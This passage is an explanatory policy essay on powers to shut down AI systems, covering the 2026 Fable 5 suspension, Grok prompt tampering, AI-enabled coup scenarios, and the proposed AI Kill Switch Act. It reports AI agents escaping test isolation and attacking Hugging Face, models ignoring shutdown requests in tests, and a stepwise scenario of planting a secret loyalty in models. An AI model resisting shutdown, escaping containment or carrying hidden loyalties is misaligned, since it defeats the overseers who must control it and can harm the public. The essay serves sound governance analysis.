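Apple could object in court before doing anything, but Anthropic had no such chance ten years later. On 9 June 2026 it released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Two days later Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power, called senior officials about a report in which Amazon's researchers had got round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

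Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost Fable at about 10 p.m.

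Agents that depended on the models also lost access to them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for customers, advised companies to look for internal tools and autonomous agents that called either model. If the wholesaler's agents had run on Fable, they would have stopped that night unless somebody had set them to switch to another model. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was still available, but the wholesaler might never have tested it on forged invoices.

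#### The government's reasons

The Commerce Department did not describe its security concern in the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds the department cited: a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a power to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence.

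*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that people could get round Fable's safeguards and obtain something that worked as a cyber weapon. He said the letter was a last resort after Anthropic refused the administration's request to repair the fault or withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that officials reportedly also feared unauthorised access from China.

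In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that no other departments had reviewed it, and said the law did not require them to for a letter of this kind.

#### Anthropic's objections

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow. As Anthropic understood it, someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic warned that recalling models for faults like this would stop nearly all releases, since no developer can make safeguards perfect.

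The company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but that this order did not meet that standard.

Anthropic later tested whether eight other models could produce the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could, including the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders supported it. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. The Miami Herald reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how serious the bypass was. The government may have had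 other evidence, but it has not published any.

The legal basis was also doubtful. A user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never receives the model, and Mayer Brown notes that the export control bureau had issued three opinions since 2009 treating remote use of software as outside its rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule on military intelligence concerns users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but the department applied the order to every foreigner. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June.

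#### How access returned

On 26 June the department let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, as well as the foreign employees of Anthropic and of those organisations. The group consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

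By then Anthropic had changed the product. It had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models for testing. The Commerce Department had ordered only a stop, but a company will agree to a lot to get its main product switched back on. This weakens the usual argument that the power to stop agents is much safer than the power to change them.

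On balance, the evidence does not show that the order was an act of capture. An elected government acted under a published law, users knew within hours, a customer could sue, and officials reversed the order in less than three weeks. But the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes personal clashes between the company and officials. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that some observers suspected the government of singling Anthropic out. A government that wanted to punish a company could have sent the same letter, and outsiders would have had no standard for judging it.

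The government did not always need an order to restrict a model. Perez recounts that OpenAI, under protest, delayed GPT-5.6 that June at the government's request, based on voluntary agreements. An executive order signed ten days before the Fable letter had asked developers to share new models before release, but it expressly did not create a licensing requirement. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit models if they do not cooperate. A request from an official who has just switched off a competitor's model is hard to refuse, and no court can review it.

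### Changes to Grok's instructions

An insider can also change a fleet without being ordered to. In February 2025, users found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without asking for approval, and the company removed the instruction.

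On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X posts about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had bypassed its review process and changed the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The company said it would publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff watch for incidents around the clock.

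Requiring a second person to approve changes and publishing the prompt were sensible measures against an employee acting alone. However, readers of a published prompt must trust that it is the one in use, and they see only one layer of the agent. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed outdated code that had fed the bot unwanted instructions for 16 hours. The company treated this as its own mistake, so a rule against unauthorised changes would not have prevented it.

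People noticed the May change within hours because Grok kept raising the subject where it made no sense. If an employee made the wholesaler's agents slightly more lenient with one supplier's invoices, the change would be much harder to notice, particularly if it were in the weights. A review also doesn't help if the person misusing the system appoints the reviewers.

### Could someone use a fleet of agents to seize power?

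In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the most dangerous form of misuse, the seizure of a country. A would-be dictator cannot do this alone, and the soldiers, police and officials he needs can refuse to help. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because an elite unit would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, whoever controlled the systems would no longer need those people's consent.

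Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to seizing power with AI. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. The leaders of an AI company or a government project could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack far better than anyone else. Or someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they seem to serve everyone but act for one person when it matters.

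A secret loyalty could spread through a central source like this:

1. An insider trains a model to favour him in rare circumstances and to behave normally otherwise.
2. The model passes its tests, because none of them includes those circumstances.
3. The developer uses the model to help build later models, and it passes the loyalty on.
4. Armies, police forces and ministries adopt the later models.
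5. The insider gives the signal.

The experiment with poisoned fish recipes provides some evidence for the first two steps, and *Subliminal Learning* (2025) provides some for the third. Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with birds. This worked only when both models started from the same base or a very similar one, as successive models from a single developer might. But a preference for owls is far simpler than a plan to support a coup at the right moment, and nobody has shown that such a loyalty would survive several generations of training.

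Auditors may be able to find a hidden objective in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team did not; it could only send the model prompts and had no access to its weights or training data. Customers and most outside researchers have the same limited access.

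#### Replies to the argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the argument's assumption of rapid adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations take decades to adopt a powerful technology, however fast laboratories improve it. That would leave time to notice a plot and change the rules. Laboratories have since improved their models very quickly, so the objection now depends mostly on slow adoption. Armies do buy equipment slowly in peacetime, but a government that feared falling behind a rival could hurry.

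Another reply is that a coup needs more than force. Courts, foreign governments and the public have to accept the new rulers, and a fleet of agents cannot make them do so. This is a good reason to doubt that a company's chief executive could take over a country. It applies less to a president, who is already recognized as a ruler and would use AI only to escape the limits on the office. Also, several companies make advanced models, so a conspirator in one of them would face opponents with their own agents, unless one company was far ahead of the others.

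Davidson and colleagues want AI systems that refuse to help with coups. The hardest objection to this remedy is that an agent that judges whether an order is lawful will sometimes disobey its central source, and its judgment may be wrong. One answer is to let an agent refuse to act but never resist being stopped or retrained. That protects people against a sudden order but not against a leader who can have the agent retrained first, so the rules also have to cover who may retrain it. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders and legislation as well as to commanders. He also notes that human soldiers are more likely than machines to object to an illegal order.

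Davidson and colleagues also propose independent audits for secret loyalties, strict security inside AI companies, and divided control over military systems. They want more than a handful of people to have access to the most powerful capabilities. This last proposal has a serious drawback, because wider access to a model that is good at hacking also helps criminals.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

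A more common problem than a coup is that nobody stops a harmful system. Perez studied some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. Two language models from different laboratories separately classified each incident by rules he had set in advance, and he kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80% of those, he found no instance of anyone stopping the system.

Perez looked at what was missing in cases where a stop had been possible but nobody made one. Cases of harm to people's money, information or society mostly lacked the legal authority to stop the system, while cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means. Giving officials more authority would therefore do little about agents unless somebody also built ways to stop them.

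The finding about what was missing is more useful than the 80% figure, which does not measure how often attempts to stop AI fail. A system that somebody stops before it does harm never becomes a reported incident, so the sample leaves out the most successful attempts. Some harms, such as a single false statement, are also over before anyone could step in. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so two models may agree on a wrong answer.

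Perez also examined 40 AI laws, rules and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained a binding duty about stopping a system. None fully covered who should coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system may start again. For the same reason, the staged return of Fable 5, with conditions at each stage, had to be improvised.

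### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that human overseers can monitor them and interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. The organisation that uses the system chooses the overseers. High-risk systems include some used in medicine, hiring and lending, but probably not an agent that pays a furniture wholesaler's invoices.

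Article 14 puts the stop button near the danger, so a nurse who sees an agent wrongly raising a dose can stop it without calling a ministry. The mention of a safe state is also valuable, because a hospital's agent should not simply stop. But Perez observes that such provisions leave the difficult details open, including what counts as a safe state and what happens if the system evades the stop. The nurse's button also stops only one hospital's system, not every copy of the same model.

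The European Commission has a separate power under Article 93 of the EU AI Act to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The request is part of a legal procedure with set powers to gather evidence, which is closer to what Anthropic asked for than the letter the company received.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no comparable law, but Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one on 23 July 2026. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency.

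The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The bill applies to companies that offer such a system as a service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary would update these definitions every year. Each covered company would have to keep the ability to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.

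Four kinds of event, called covered incidents, could trigger an order:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It acts in a way that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights.

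The last item sets no minimum amount of harm. Read literally, it might cover an agent that ignores a request to stop in order to finish its work, as several leading models did in the *ShutdownMod* tests. An official with a grudge could probably find a covered incident at any large AI company.

An order would work like this:

1. The company reports a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it, though the Secretary does not have to wait for the report.
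2. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that an incident has occurred.
3. The Secretary orders action in proportion to the incident, up to a complete shutdown.
4. The company carries out the order, preserves the weights and records, tells users as far as practicable, and confirms that it has complied. The department then checks this and reports to Congress.
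5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails.
6. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, within 60 days of receiving it.

Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense if agents are attacking a power grid, because a week's delay could make the order useless. But the same official makes the decision and hears the first appeal, and can reject that appeal by not responding. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system.

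Breaking the law could cost up to $2 million a day, and disobeying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model makes about $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty is about 15 times its daily revenue. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, the same penalty is about 15% of daily revenue, and the company might choose to pay it while fighting the order in court. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes penalties that rise with a company's worldwide revenue, which would avoid this problem.

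#### Gaps and present status

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had attacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. According to Perez's summary of the later investigations, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and broke out onto the internet, and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

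The bill might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that covered incidents exclude those in structured testing and that OpenAI had not released the model. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they reached the open internet, since the bill defines adversarial testing as taking place in a controlled environment. Even then, the bill would apply only if the company offered the system to others. In any case, no official could have ordered OpenAI to stop its agents while nobody knew they were OpenAI's.

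The bill probably would not have covered Fable 5 either, because Fable did what a user asked rather than pursuing a goal of its own. It would also leave the Commerce Department's existing powers in place, so the department could send another letter like the first.

In late November 2026, the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If it doesn't, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

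| | The Fable 5 directive | AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced | Article 14 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a stop | The Commerce Department | The Secretary of Homeland Security | People chosen by the organisation using the system |
| Grounds | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | A covered incident | The overseer's judgement |
| What it reaches | Every user, because Anthropic could not separate foreigners | Up to every user of the company's system | One organisation's system |
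| Challenge | A lawsuit | A request to the Secretary, then a court | An internal matter |
| Restart | When the department agrees | Not specified | When the organisation decides |

### Should a state hold the switch?

The best argument for giving the state such a power is that a company should not be the only judge of whether its own product is too dangerous to run. The company loses money every hour the product is off, while strangers bear much of the harm. The company's leaders may also be the ones misusing the system, in which case nobody inside can be relied on to stop them. Rep. Ted Lieu stressed in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (August 2026) that OpenAI's agents had roamed the internet for four days and used exposed logins to enter at least four services. Support for some such power is broad. Even Zvi, a fierce critic of the Fable order, thinks the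 White House must be able to demand a takedown for a good reason (*The Once And Future Fable #3*).

The best argument against letting a government order shutdowns is that governments are among those most likely to take over the central source. A president attempting a coup would gain a great deal by switching off the agents that journalists, opponents and courts rely on. The Kill Switch Act covers only companies that sell access to others, so the president could switch off everyone else's agents and keep those the government built for its own use. Even a well-meaning government gives attackers another route, because they could forge an order or deceive the officials who issue one. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and argues that a kill switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. That seems too strong, since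 the bill requires companies to keep an ability most of them already have, and the danger comes mainly from who may order its use and on what grounds.

Both sides have proposed safeguards, and they overlap a good deal. Lieu's bill provides for consultation, proportionate action, a report to Congress and court review. Amodei would let the government block a model only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that makes those dangers worse. His proposal also includes a prior examination by an independent assessor and protection against favouritism. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the process, so that a government cannot switch models on and off by private letter. OpenAI prefers a weaker arrangement in which, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator could not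 block a release.

Perez focuses on making sure that a stop works. He would require every party that can halt an agent, including the companies that supply its computing power, to keep the means to do so, and would give independent evaluators access to the evidence. He also wants fallbacks that do not depend on AI for when a stop fails. A hospital needs these fallbacks even if stops work, because a dispute it has no part in might shut off its agents on a Friday evening. It could also keep an open-weight model ready on its own machines as a safeguard against that loss.

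The state should probably have a narrow power to stop AI agents, because in some emergencies a company will be unable or unwilling to stop its own. But the Kill Switch Act needs at least two changes. An order should lapse after a few days unless a judge renews it, so that officials could still act immediately but could not, on their own, keep a company shut down until it gave in. The government should also have to publish its reasons within that time, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. If the Commerce Department had faced both rules in June, it would have had to show a judge within days why Fable 5 was more dangerous than the models it left running.
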